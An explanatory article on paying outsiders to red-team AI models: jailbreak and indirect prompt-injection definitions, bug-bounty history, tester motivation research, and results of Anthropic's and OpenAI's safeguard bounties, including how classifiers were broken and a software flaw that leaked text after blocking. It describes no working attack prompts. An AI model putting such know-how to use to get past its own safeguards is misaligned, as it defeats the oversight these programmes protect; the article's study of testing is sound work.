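# Bounties and Prizes for Independent Red-Teaming and Safety Evaluation of AI Models

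## What bounties, prizes and hackathons pay testers to do

Sponsors use bounties, prize contests and hackathons to recruit people outside an AI company to look for faults in its models. AI companies test their own models before release, but anyone can probe a model once it is public. Security researchers, academics, students and hobbyists do so, often for little money or none. A sponsor's terms determine whether testers are paid for the hours in which they find nothing, and influence which faults they look for.

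An imaginary homework tutor will help explain the main terms. It is a chatbot whose developer wants it to teach methods and never write out a pupil's finished answer.

*Red-teaming* means deliberately trying to make a model or its safeguards fail, so as to report the failure. For example, someone who coaxes the tutor into writing a whole essay and then tells the developer has red-teamed it. The practice comes from the military and from computer security. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) describes a red team exercise as a structured effort to find flaws in a plan, an organisation or a technical system, often by people who adopt an attacker's mindset. A *safety evaluation* is planned measurement of what a model does or can do, and it has a result whether or not anything goes wrong. For example, a tester might put the same 500 homework questions to every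 new version of the tutor and record the number of finished answers, even if it is zero.

A *jailbreak* is an input that makes a model give answers its developer has forbidden, here a message that gets the tutor to write out exercise 7. If the same technique works for algebra, French and history, it is a *universal jailbreak*, which is more serious because whoever has it doesn't need to devise a new technique for each question.

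*Indirect prompt injection* is an attack on agents, which are models that act on a user's behalf by browsing, sending mail or buying things. The attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read. For example, a user might ask an agent to pick a café, and one café's website might contain a hidden instruction to rank that café first. The user has typed nothing unusual and may never notice.

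One reason to involve outsiders is that developers' tests before release can miss rare failures. If a model fails badly once in 100,000 conversations, a team that runs 10,000 test conversations has roughly a one in ten chance of seeing the failure, while a public that holds a million conversations a day will meet it about ten times daily. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021) notes more generally that AI systems are complex enough for some flaws to escape detection before release, and that experts may have little incentive to address harms from their own organisation's products. Brundage and colleagues argued that people who did not build a system may find it easier to think like an attacker. As an example of a flaw that took serious analysis to uncover, they cited the racial bias that Ziad Obermeyer and co-workers found in an algorithm affecting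 millions of patients.

Automated testing weakens the argument from numbers, though not the argument from motive, because a company that can run a million conversations overnight has less need of a crowd for volume. A report on safety bounties from the research organisation Rethink Priorities raises an objection to them, predicting that adversarial testing will produce more harmful model behaviour as capabilities grow and so become riskier. Nobody in this debate proposes outside testing as a substitute for the developer's own work. Avin and colleagues wrote that bounties do not shift the burden from developers, who should put more resources into finding flaws before release.

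### Who pays for an empty search

Under a *bounty*, the sponsor promises a payment for each finding that meets published conditions. Testers who find nothing valid are not paid, so they bear the whole risk of an unsuccessful search, which can be large. *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025) describes a programme that collected reproducible cases of AI agents pursuing unintended or unsafe goals. Over five weeks in August and September 2025, the organisers received 295 submissions and rewarded nine, about 3%. At that rate, a hypothetical $1,000 award would be worth about $30 per submission on average, not counting people who searched but had nothing to submit.

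A *prize contest* has a fixed pool of money, which the sponsor divides by rank or points. The sponsor knows the total cost in advance but may have to pay for weak entries in a poor year. Entrants may do good work and win nothing, a risk that bounty hunters mostly avoid. In 2022 the nonprofit Bias Buccaneers ran a contest to build a model that labels images of faces by skin tone, perceived gender and age group. According to *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025), it offered $6,000, $4,000 and $2,000 for the first three places and another $4,000 for the best model built without labelled images. Contestants had about six weeks. Prize pools for attacking models have since grown much larger. The security company Gray Swan relaunched its contest in October 2026 with $300,000 in prize money (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

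At a *hackathon*, people test or build together for a day or a weekend, with small prizes or none, and much of the reward comes in kind. On OpenAI's *Apply for Support for Community-Led Hackathons* form, organisers can request API credits for using the company's models, access to its coding tool Codex, prizes, materials and expert support. If nobody finds anything, the organiser has still paid for the room and the participants have still given up their time, though they may have learned something or met a future colleague.

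The remaining method is the usual one of paying testers per completed task or per hour. The payer bears the risk that testing finds no problems, because a tester who reports that everything worked earns the same as one who reports a serious failure. This method suits routine evaluation tasks, such as rerunning last month's test on this month's model.

Who bears the risk also affects what the sponsor learns. If nobody claims a bounty in three months, the model may be sound, or few people may have tried, or they may have given up after a day. The sponsor cannot tell which, because it paid nobody to record failed attempts. A sponsor who buys 400 hours of testing that finds nothing at least knows how much testing was done. Bounties therefore fit red-teaming, where the sponsor wants to buy failures, much better than safety evaluation, where somebody has to report the tests that found nothing.

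### From software bugs to AI models

Bounties come from the software industry, where they took decades to catch on. In 1983 Hunter & Ready, a Silicon Valley startup, offered a Volkswagen Beetle to anyone who found a bug in its VRTX operating system, according to *Bounties Mount for Bugs* in Communications of the ACM. The offer was partly a boast about the product's quality, and few companies copied it. In 1995 Netscape offered cash and merchandise for security bugs in the test version of its Navigator 2.0 browser. The idea took off nine years later with a programme from Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, according to Duo's *Lawyers, Bugs, and Money*.

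Large companies had a fair reason not to pay for bug reports, because they were already getting them for free. According to Luta Security, whose founder later launched Microsoft's first bounties, Microsoft executives vowed never to pay for bugs at a time when outsiders were sending the company several hundred thousand free reports a year. About three years later, Microsoft was paying. By then Google had already set a price of $1,337 per security bug, in 2010.

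Bounties became routine partly because, from 2012, companies could hire the platforms HackerOne and Bugcrowd to receive reports, check them and pass them to the right engineers. Communications of the ACM reported that HackerOne's payments to hackers rose from $7 million in 2016 to $12 million in 2017. The US Department of Defense used the platform in 2016 for a programme named Hack the Pentagon. Bounties usually suited both sides, because the researcher got money and a lawful way to report, and the company got time to repair the flaw before the public heard of it. Some researchers disliked the terms. Kevin Finisterre, who found that the drone maker DJI had exposed its customers' data, turned down $30,000 because DJI wanted him to sign a nondisclosure agreement.

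In an appendix to *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) raised two questions that they left open. The first was whether AI vendors should offer bounties for AI-specific exploits. The second was whether a government, a non-governmental organisation or a philanthropist could pay where the vendor was unwilling or unable, for example when the target was a popular open-source machine-learning framework.

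In 2020, Brundage and colleagues, a much larger group that included several of the same people, recommended that AI developers pilot "bias and safety bounties". They wrote that outsiders had too little incentive to look for such problems and no formal process for reporting them. They listed what any programme would have to work out, including rates for different severities, a way of judging submissions, timely disclosure, and some protection against perverse incentives. They also doubted whether there were enough bounty hunters to give strong assurance about a system. The proposal no longer included the third-party payer of 2018. It was addressed to developers, so in the first programmes the company under test would control the payments.

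Twitter ran a contest to find bias in its image-cropping algorithm in July 2021. OpenAI followed with a feedback contest that opened on 30 November 2022, the day it released ChatGPT, and closed at the end of December. Users submitted harmful or untruthful outputs through a feedback form, and three OpenAI employees scored the entries. The rules in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Feedback Contest* (2022) gave equal weight to insight into harms in "real-world, non-adversarial conditions", novelty, and ideas for gathering feedback from more kinds of people. Each winner got $500 in API credits, which could not be exchanged for cash, and every entrant gave OpenAI a perpetual, royalty-free right to use their submission.

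OpenAI's rules allowed at most twenty prizes, one per person, so the company would give away no more than $10,000 in OpenAI credit. The contest is a poor guide to what paid attackers can find, because its first criterion concerned ordinary use and it offered skilled people very little.

OpenAI began paying cash for security flaws in April 2023, through a bounty on Bugcrowd. *OpenAI will pay you to join its ‘bug bounty program’* (Pringle, 2023) reported payments from $200 up to $20,000 and fourteen accepted flaws within about a day. The average payout was $1,287.50, although most rewards were between $200 and $300. OpenAI had rewarded 409 vulnerabilities by March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*, and had raised the top payout to $172,000 by November 2026, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000*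 (Pogorelec, 2026). But the 2023 bounty did not pay for jailbreaks, which ChatGPT's users were then finding and which come first in the list of exclusions reproduced in BetaNews' *OpenAI launches bug bounty program to help boost ChatGPT security*. A report about the content of prompts and responses could earn a reward only if it had a further, directly verifiable effect on the security of a service in scope. Other reports about content went to an unpaid feedback form.

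### Why a model flaw is not quite a bug

OpenAI explained the exclusion by saying that model safety problems "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", as quoted by TechTarget. The explanation has considerable merit, though it can easily sound like an excuse for not paying.

Most software bugs recur when someone repeats the steps that caused them. A language model usually picks its words with an element of randomness, so the same message may get a forbidden answer now and a refusal a minute later. A claim that a jailbreak "works" therefore needs a success rate. When OpenAI (2026) opened a bounty for prompt injection against its agents in March 2026, it required that the behaviour be reproducible at least 50% of the time. This makes reports easier to check, because there is only about a 3% chance that five independent attempts will all fail to reproduce a behaviour that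 occurs half the time. But the threshold also excludes an attack that works 5% of the time, even though an attacker who can try it twenty times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

It is harder to agree on whether a model's output is harmful than on whether a system has exposed private data. A system that lets a stranger read another customer's invoices is clearly broken, but people will disagree about whether a model has a flaw if it writes something rude or gives easily found information. OpenAI excludes both for lack of demonstrable impact. The organisers of Generative Red Team 2, a public testing event at the hacker conference DEF CON, sought a clearer standard in the model's own documentation. Testers had to argue that their data showed a violation of what the documentation claimed, as *To Err is AI* (2024) describes. One bad answer was still weak evidence, and after half a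 day of judging the organisers set $50 for a single valid prompt and $500 for evidence that the model card, the published description of the model, needed changing, according to AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes*.

A jailbreak is usually harder to fix than a software bug. A programmer can often fix a bug by changing a few lines of code, then run the exploit again to check. A model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set in training, with no line of code that controls a particular response. The developer may have to retrain the model or add a filter, and either remedy can block harmless requests or miss a close variant of the same jailbreak. In 2018, Brundage and colleagues asked what the equivalent of "patching" would be for AI. OpenAI's 2023 terms left that question unanswered and promised credit for a "unique vulnerability that leads to a code or configuration change",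 a test that even a dangerous jailbreak might well fail. Brundage and colleagues had been more generous in 2020, when they suggested that a bounty could be worth paying even if no fix was ready, because users benefit from accurate documentation of what a system gets wrong.

Sponsors can still pay for jailbreaks, but these problems push them towards narrow offers. OpenAI's public safety bounty of March 2026 still left jailbreaks to occasional private campaigns. NDTV's *OpenAI Doubles Bounty Reward To $50,000 In Safety Push* reported that in July the company made one of those campaigns permanent, with up to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak of its biological safeguards. Requiring a technique to consistently defeat one named set of protections reduces the role of luck and disputes over whether the result matters, but it also leaves most jailbreaks unpaid.

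## Who takes part, and what payment does to their motives

The people who spread the first ChatGPT jailbreaks had no bounty to claim. They posted screenshots on Twitter and Reddit, often within hours of a model's release, and developers learned from the posts because they had too few testers of their own. For *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 such people in December 2022 and January 2023 about what they were doing and why.

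Inie and colleagues began with the people who posted most about attacking language models, then asked each one to suggest others. The participants included research scientists, an artist, a game designer, a penetration tester (someone companies hire to break into their systems) and a person who did inventory at a cannabis farm. Nearly all were men. The researchers approached twelve people who were not men, and four agreed to talk.

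The study used grounded theory, a method that builds an explanation from what participants say and does not try to measure how common each view is. It therefore reports frequency in words, where "most" means more than 14 of the 28 participants and "many" means 7 to 13. Most participants had mainly *intrinsic* motivation, meaning that they found the activity itself interesting or enjoyable, and they did it in their own time. "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" said one. Another described a trance of trial and error in which he could spend an hour or two without meaning to.

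Many participants also worried about harm. One wanted to show OpenAI's chief executive that he did not have powerful AI under control, because safeguards failed as soon as someone clever attacked them. Several doubted that the rude or racist outputs reported in the press were the important ones. Participants most often mentioned misinformation, automated hacking and the ease of hijacking any system that takes instructions in ordinary language.

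Participants also had *extrinsic* motives, which concern what they gain from the activity. Some tested models for a living, and one hoped someone would hire him to do it. Many enjoyed the attention. One had asked ChatGPT to rewrite "Baby Got Back" in the style of the Canterbury Tales, and about 100,000 people saw the result.

These interviews took place several months before OpenAI's cash bounty, and the researchers found participants through public posts, so people who would test only for money, or who kept jailbreaks private, were unlikely to be in the sample. ChatGPT was then a few weeks old, and its novelty probably also attracted people. Participants' enthusiasm also led to poor record-keeping. Most had no organised way of saving their prompts or the model's answers, though many thought they should.

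### What bug hunters want

Software bug hunters have had paid programmes for much longer than AI red-teamers, so they are a better guide to what people want once money is on offer. In *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty*, Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023) asked 56 hunters to list everything that mattered to them, then had 159 rate the items, and interviewed 24 about their reasons. They used the ratings to calculate a score for each benefit. The chance that a hunter puts one benefit above another is the first benefit's score divided by the sum of both scores.

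Money scored highest at 0.191, followed by learning at 0.170 and enjoyment at 0.140. These scores imply that a hunter would rank money above learning only about 53% of the time. Reputation scored second lowest at 0.048, although earlier researchers had thought it might rival money. Merchandise, subscriptions and other rewards in kind scored lowest at 0.013, which is discouraging for sponsors who hope to pay in credits.

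The low score for reputation may understate its practical use, since hunters who care little for reputation in itself may still need it to earn money. Nine interviewees said programmes do not take hunters seriously without a reputation, and five said it helped them get invitations to private programmes.

Eight of the 24 interviewees said something mattered more to them than money. One sought out programmes that paid nothing, because bugs were easier to find there. For most hunters, the work was a sideline. Of the 115 people in the rating survey who gave their yearly income from bounties, 90 earned less than $30,000, and 33 of those earned less than $1,000. Just over half spent less than ten hours a week on bounty work.

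Akgul and colleagues recruited mainly by messaging people who already had a public bug report, so their survey largely misses hunters who gave up before their first success. It included 147 men and two women, and about 80% of those who gave their age were under 30. The largest regional group lived in South Asia. They warn that who the hunters are probably affects which companies and vulnerabilities get attention. The same could happen with AI models, since testers' language and experience help determine which harmful answers they think to look for.

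### When payment backfires

Psychologists have argued since the early 1970s that paying people for something they do for fun can lead them to do less of it, an effect they call *crowding out*. If most jailbreakers test models for fun, paying them could therefore reduce testing.

In a 1971 experiment, Edward Deci had students play with a puzzle in three sessions. He paid one group for solving it in the second session. In the third, when neither group was paid, the students who had been paid earlier spent less time on the puzzle than those who had never been paid. One explanation is that people infer their motives partly from their own behavior. A student who solved puzzles for money would conclude that the money was the reason, and lose interest when it stopped.

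*A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards* (Deci, Koestner and Ryan, 1999) combined 128 studies of how rewards affect motivation. Rewards for working on a task lowered people's later willingness to do it freely by 0.40 standard deviations, rewards for completing it by 0.36, and rewards for doing it well by 0.28. An effect of 0.36 means, roughly, that the average rewarded person later did less of the task by choice than 64% of unrewarded people did. The interest people reported fell by less, about 0.15 when they were rewarded for working on the task and 0.17 when they were rewarded for completing it.

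Hourly pay most resembles the first kind of reward and a prize contest the third, so by these figures contests would reduce a tester's later enthusiasm the least. But the three effects are close in size and come from short experiments on tasks very different from red-teaming, so they aren't a sound basis for choosing a payment scheme.

Other psychologists disputed the finding. Judy Cameron and David Pierce had concluded from their own 1994 meta-analysis that the harm was limited and easy to prevent. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001) called that analysis seriously flawed in *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education*. Their opponents replied with another meta-analysis, *Pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation: The myth continues*.

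Deci's experiment looked at what people do after payment ends, so its results should worry a company that closes its bounty after three months more than one that keeps paying. The company that stops may be left with fewer volunteers than it started with. Deci and colleagues also found that praise raised motivation, whereas payment lowered it. Many bug hunters get very little praise, and those Akgul and colleagues surveyed rated slow or missing replies as their biggest problem. Answering reports promptly may raise morale more than a slightly larger reward would.

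### Small payments and no payments

In *Pay Enough* (1998), economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini described two experiments in Israel that looked at effort while money was still on offer. In one, 160 students each received 60 shekels for turning up and had 45 minutes to answer 50 questions from a university admissions test. A quarter of them got nothing more, while the others also got 0.1 (about three US cents), 1 or 3 shekels for each correct answer.

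In the second experiment, ninety pairs of teenagers collected donations door to door for a charity. They first heard a talk about the importance of the cause. The researchers then promised a third of the pairs 1% of what they collected and another third 10%, and offered the rest no money.

| Average result | No payment | Small payment | Larger payment | Largest payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 50 | 28.4 | 23.1 (0.1 shekel each) | 34.7 (1 shekel each) | 34.1 (3 shekels each) |
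| Shekels collected per pair | 239 | 154 (1%) | 219 (10%) | not tested |

In both experiments, people did less for a small payment than for none. Higher pay restored their effort, although the teenagers on 10% still did no better than the volunteers. *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000), the published version, argues that any offer of money makes people see the task as a paid job, and three cents is bad pay for a job. Its title has become a much-quoted rule.

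Gneezy and Rustichini also asked 53 other students to act as employers. Each would earn 1 shekel for every question their test-taker got right, and could choose to give the test-taker a tenth of it. Forty-six chose to pay, even though this payment led to worse performance, on average, than no payment. Sponsors who offer token rewards may be making the same mistake.

The evidence that small payments lower performance is not conclusive. In the test experiment, if payment had no effect, a gap as large as the one between no payment and the smallest payment would still arise by chance about 9% of the time. For the collection experiment the figure was about 10%, and researchers usually want less than 5%. Much of the gap in the test came from people who barely tried. Eleven of the 40 students on the smallest payment got fewer than 16 answers right, compared with six in the unpaid group. Without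 those students, the smallest-payment group averaged 30.7 correct answers and the unpaid group 33.1, a difference that chance could easily explain.

Individuals also varied more than the payment groups did. According to a reanalysis quoted by Decision Science News, the groups' median scores differed by at most 13 correct answers. Within the 1-shekel group, students at the 25th and 75th percentiles differed by the same amount. A sponsor may therefore gain more by attracting a few talented testers than by getting the payment exactly right.

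The dip may also occur because people infer from an offer of payment that the task is, for example, dull or difficult. Testers offered $50 for a serious jailbreak could likewise conclude that the developer does not much mind being jailbroken. Gneezy and Rustichini pointed out that an amount can be too small without being trivial. They thought a professor given a smaller office might react worse to an extra $200 a month than to no compensation at all. An experienced security engineer may feel the same about a modest cheque for a weekend's work he would happily have done for nothing.

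### When payment adds effort

Volunteers and paid staff have long worked together on open-source software, whose code anyone may use and improve. Lakhani and Wolf (2005), in *Why Hackers Do What They Do*, surveyed 684 developers from 287 open-source projects in 2001 and 2002. About 40% counted as paid because they either received money directly or contributed during working hours with a supervisor's knowledge.

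Payment did not seem to make open-source work less enjoyable. Among paid contributors, 43% said they took part because the code was intellectually stimulating to write, against 46% of volunteers, too small a difference to mean much. The two groups felt equally creative. Paid developers spent 17.7 hours a week on open-source projects and volunteers 11.7. Feeling creative was the strongest predictor of hours on a project, with about twice the effect of being paid. Lakhani and Wolf also tested whether payment weakened the link between feeling creative and hours, as it would if pay crowded out intrinsic motivation, and found no significant evidence that it did.

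This was a survey, so it cannot show what would have happened to the same developers without pay. Employers may have picked the keenest programmers, or keen programmers may have looked for jobs that let them contribute. *Motivation and Sorting in Open Source Software Innovation* (Belenzon and Schankerman, 2008) found that developers sort themselves strongly between projects by licence, size and corporate sponsorship. Payment for testing may likewise affect who takes part more than it affects each person's motives. A bounty could attract people who would never have tested a chatbot for fun, while some hobbyists keep testing elsewhere.

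Crowding out may also depend on how motivated people already are. In *Don't pay the highly motivated too much*, Dorner and Lancsar (2023) tried to reconcile the rule "pay enough or don't pay at all" with the rival rule "pay, but not too much". They predicted that payment would crowd out more motivation in people who had more to begin with. If so, the devoted hobbyists whom Inie and colleagues met would be the riskiest people to pay, and people with no interest in jailbreaking would be the safest.

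Bounties differ from these arrangements because payment is uncertain. Gneezy and Rustichini's students knew that each correct answer would earn money, and open-source staff draw a salary. A bounty hunter sees a large advertised reward but has a small chance of getting it. Testers who focus on the advertised sum may feel well paid until a submission is rejected, while those who consider the odds may feel insulted from the start. Neither the experiments nor the open-source survey shows which reaction is more common.

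Competition for money has not ended cooperation, at least among bug hunters. Of the 24 whom Akgul and colleagues interviewed, 22 said that hunters regularly shared information, even though normally only the first to report a bug gets paid. The early jailbreakers also borrowed freely from one another and were careful to give credit, but sharing was easy for them because nobody stood to lose a reward.

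### The Arena's community

Gray Swan's Arena, the contest platform that reopened in October 2026, has to keep a large group of amateurs interested for years. Kahn reported that its community grew to about 15,000 people after the first launch in September 2024, measured by membership of its Discord channel. That count is generous because it includes people who joined once and never came back. The top performer on the original Arena was a Melbourne lawyer who was good at tricking models into breaking their rules.

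Persuasive skill is less useful to testers now that the new targets are agents rather than chatbots. A tester who tries indirect prompt injection may first have to configure a whole test environment. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to test the leading models. Membership had not fallen, but he said that keeping people engaged had taken a lot of work and that without it, membership "definitely would be shrinking."

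Prize money can account for only part of their loyalty. If Gray Swan divided the relaunch's $300,000 equally among 15,000 people, each would get $20. Several of its other offers match what bug hunters say they value, and give people who will probably never win much a chance to learn and a possible career. Beginners now have easier challenges that stay open between major competitions, and training certificates they can use to show their skills. Top performers may be invited to work on Gray Swan's testing engagements. Fredrikson thought an undergraduate from a non-technical subject could become "pretty competent" without years of experience.

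Fredrikson has an interest in all of this, because Gray Swan helps AI companies test their models, and a large community that takes constant effort to maintain is a good reason to hire Gray Swan instead of recruiting testers directly. His remark about shrinking is more believable than a boast, since a company gains little by admitting that its members might drift away. But he gave no figures for how many people still compete, or how many beginners go on to paid work.

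### Costs to the testers

Most of the early jailbreakers outside professional teams estimated that a single attack took between 15 minutes and an afternoon, or occasionally a day if they planned to write it up. These hours add up when a programme rejects nearly all submissions. If each of the 286 unrewarded submissions to the 2025 Misalignment Bounty had taken four hours, entrants would have spent more than 1,100 hours without reward, equal to over half a year of full-time work.

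Testers who need the income will regard unpaid hours as a loss, though those who test for fun may not. Nine of Akgul and colleagues' interviewees mentioned uncertainty about whether and when they would be paid, and one called the days or weeks without a single bug "kind of depressing". Four kept a full-time job for stability, and one of those four thought hunting bugs full-time might have harmed his mental health.

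The outputs that AI testers look for can also upset them. One participant in Inie and colleagues' study was trying out a model meant to act as a counsellor and told it about some ordinary problems, and the model suggested suicide. Another described a website that generated illustrated children's stories until someone attacked it, after which it displayed pictures of beheadings.

Inie and colleagues suggest that a person who goads a model for twenty turns will probably not be very shocked when it produces something toxic. That is reasonable when the output is an insult, but the participant with the counselling model had not goaded it. Reading violent or sexual material for hours can still be harmful even when a tester expects it, and testers often have to read it to know whether an attack worked.

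Payment per finding makes it harder for testers to stop a disturbing search, because they earn nothing if they give up halfway, whereas testers on hourly contracts can ask for a different task.

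## Bounties that AI developers pay per finding

Anthropic pays testers who can get dangerous biological information past the safeguards on its Claude models. This bounty is a good first example of paying per finding because Anthropic has published unusually full rules and results for it.

The safeguards are *Constitutional Classifiers*, separate models that monitor conversations with Claude and block dangerous ones. Anthropic trains them on examples it generates from a "constitution", a list of what Claude may and may not help with. For instance, the classifiers should let a student get help with chemistry homework but stop someone who wants to make a chemical weapon.

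### From application to payment

Testers apply to Anthropic's bug bounty program by filling in a form. According to *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), the company reviews applications as they arrive and invites successful applicants through HackerOne. They must sign a nondisclosure agreement before taking part. Anthropic (2025) said it was limiting entry to an earlier round so that it could respond to submissions quickly.

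Accepted testers get free access to a test version of Anthropic's most advanced model, with the same classifiers as the public version, and may use it only for authorised red-teaming. Anthropic set up this dedicated access and stopped giving testers general credits partly because free use of an expensive model can attract people who want it for other purposes, according to Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Their count of attempts to break the classifiers excludes anyone whose messages the classifiers refused 5% of the time or less, because they might not have been red-teaming.

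Anthropic gives testers a fixed set of harmful biology questions and asks them to find one technique that gets detailed answers to all of them. Fixed questions make submissions easy to compare, but a technique tuned to those questions might fail on others. During the tests that Cunningham and colleagues describe, Anthropic replaced four of its eight questions and gave testers the old ones, with their marking schemes, to help them improve their submissions.

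Language models grade the answers. A model without safeguards first answers each question to show how much detail is available, and the grading models turn its answer into a checklist. A tester's answer passes if it scores at least half as many points as the unprotected model's answer. An attack that passes on at least six of the eight questions counts as a *high-risk vulnerability*.

Testers submit the attack with an estimate of how long it took to develop. Anthropic pays on a sliding scale, up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak. It has adjusted the scale to pay more for attacks that work on every question and less for those that work on only a few, and added a 5% bonus for each answer that has at least three-quarters as much detail as the unprotected model's.

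A sliding scale reduces the risk to testers, since someone who mostly succeeds may still be paid. But Anthropic alone decides whether a submission qualifies. Outsiders can't easily check its decisions, because the questions and the submissions are confidential.

### What the early rounds found

Anthropic's first offers were smaller. At first it paid invited researchers for safety problems they found in its public models. In August 2024, *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of safeguards that Anthropic had not yet released. The offer covered cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

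Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe a test with the same top reward. They invited 405 people through HackerOne to get answers to ten CBRN questions from a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with prototype classifiers. In its post announcing the results, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic counted 183 active participants, each of whom had sent at least 15 messages and triggered at least three blocks.

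Sharma and colleagues estimate that these 183 people spent 4,720 hours on the task over two months, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They based the estimate on usage logs, calibrated with participants' own reports. Nobody found a technique that got the model to answer all ten questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model. When the researchers required roughly the same detail, nobody got the model to answer more than six.

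One report did appear to succeed. The researchers traced it to a software error that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens, or fragments of text, after a classifier had correctly flagged the answer. A team that tested only the classifier would have missed this error, which is a reason to test the whole product, as outsiders naturally do.

The prototype was also harder to break because it refused too many harmless requests to be practical. A filter that blocked every message would withstand any amount of red-teaming. The test therefore shows that skilled people struggled against a very strict filter, but it would be more useful to know whether they would struggle against one that customers could tolerate.

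Anthropic next let the public test its classifiers. From 3 to 10 February 2025, participants tried to get a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight questions about chemical weapons, one per level. Anthropic offered no money at first, but on the third day it announced $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

Anthropic's jailbreak challenge drew 13,960 people, who spent more than 10,000 hours on it. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* counts only 339 participants, with more than 300,000 chats between them. According to Anthropic's post, those 339 were the people who passed at least one level. Four people passed every level, about 0.03% of everyone who tried and 1% of those who passed at least one.

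Anthropic judged that one of the four entrants had a universal jailbreak and that another's was borderline, because it needed substantial changes for some questions. The other two had answered all eight questions with techniques that were not universal. Anthropic paid the four $55,000 in total, of which $30,000 was for the two advertised prizes and $25,000 went to entrants it had not promised to pay.

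Nobody passed all eight levels of Anthropic's challenge in the first five days. If the company had closed it on the Friday, it could have truthfully announced that thousands of people had failed. The four successes came on the last two days, after several days of practice and three or four days after Anthropic announced the prizes. Either the practice or the money may have made the difference.

Participants had some advantages over real attackers. They learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone who meant to use the answer would have to follow its instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have investigated suspicious accounts and updated its defences. However, a determined attacker would have more than a week.

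In its 2026 post about the next generation of classifiers, Anthropic wrote that it had run a bug bounty on the first generation "in which one universal jailbreak was found". Anthropic did not name the programme, but the description fits the February challenge better than the two-month bounty, which found no universal jailbreaks. HackerOne helped to run the challenge, Anthropic paid cash for successes, and exactly one technique met the company's definition of universal. The challenge was arguably closer to a prize contest than a bounty, since it promised money only to the first people who succeeded.

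### Better classifiers and a larger reward

In May 2025 Anthropic raised the top reward to $25,000 for a short round on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, again with unreleased classifiers. It closed the round on 18 May and four days later moved the participants to a new programme on Claude Opus 4. It also began accepting reports from people who had seen universal jailbreaks for biological weapons on social media or public forums.

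Cunningham and colleagues later published results for four versions of the classifiers. They grouped the results by version rather than by bounty round, so not every finding can be matched to a reward. The oldest version protected Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model in the May round. Testers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in that version across 695,000 attempts. Four of these attacks got the model to answer all the questions with half the detail of the unprotected model, and testers reported that finding one took 27 hours on average. The older classifiers therefore had more than the single universal jailbreak that Anthropic mentioned in its post.

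The next version checked each answer together with its question, whereas the older one checked them separately. Testers found two high-risk vulnerabilities in 226,000 attempts, including one universal jailbreak that took 100 hours. Another version used less computation, with a small classifier that passed suspicious conversations to a larger one. Testers made 569,000 attempts against this version and found five high-risk vulnerabilities, but no bounty participant found an attack on it that worked for all eight questions.

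The final version, which Anthropic built for everyday use with Claude Sonnet 4.5, went through an estimated 1,736 hours of red-teaming and about 198,000 attempts. Testers found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no technique that got answers to all eight questions. Over-blocking might explain the prototype's resistance, but it can't explain this version's, which refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

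Cunningham and colleagues call this the most robust of their systems. The comparison with the version just before it is weaker than it looks, because it depends on a single finding. If the final version had been no better than its predecessor, 198,000 attempts would have produced an average of 1.7 high-risk vulnerabilities, with about a 48% chance of one or none. The improvement over the oldest version is more convincing. At that version's rate, the average would have been 3.7, with only about a 12% chance of one or none. Both calculations treat attempts as independent and equally skilled, which they certainly weren't.

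The claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak also depends on the definition. Early in their paper, Cunningham and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that consistently works on a majority of the target questions, but when they report results, they require all eight. The one high-risk vulnerability in the final version must have worked on six or seven, so a reader could reasonably say that the testers found a universal jailbreak under the earlier definition.

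All the paper's authors worked at Anthropic, but outsiders did much of the testing. HackerOne supported the red-teamers who took part in the bounty. Cunningham and colleagues also thank the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the research nonprofit FAR.AI for testing various versions, but they don't break down the 1,736 hours by group or say which versions these organisations tested.

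A bounty can find nothing even when experts could break the system. According to a footnote in the paper, expert red-teamers working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the cheaper version, which had withstood 569,000 attempts by bounty participants. The experts needed substantial effort and automated tools. People with these skills may not want to do weeks of work for a chance of $35,000, particularly if someone will pay them for their time. The bounty's result is therefore some evidence about what a capable freelancer can do in their spare time, but much weaker evidence about what a well-equipped team can do.

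### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI also pays for universal jailbreaks of its biological safeguards, but its early rounds offered prizes to whoever succeeded first. The *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first tester to find one prompt that got the model to answer ten biology and chemistry questions from a new chat without setting off the moderation system. The first team to get all ten answered using several prompts would receive $10,000. OpenAI chose participants from applicants and its own list of trusted testers, and testing began on 16 September 2025.

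OpenAI did not guarantee a reward to a tester who came second, although it could make smaller awards for partial success. Anthropic offers to pay for each new technique, which gives testers more reason to continue after a rival has succeeded. This also benefits the developer, since a second universal jailbreak may exploit a different weakness.

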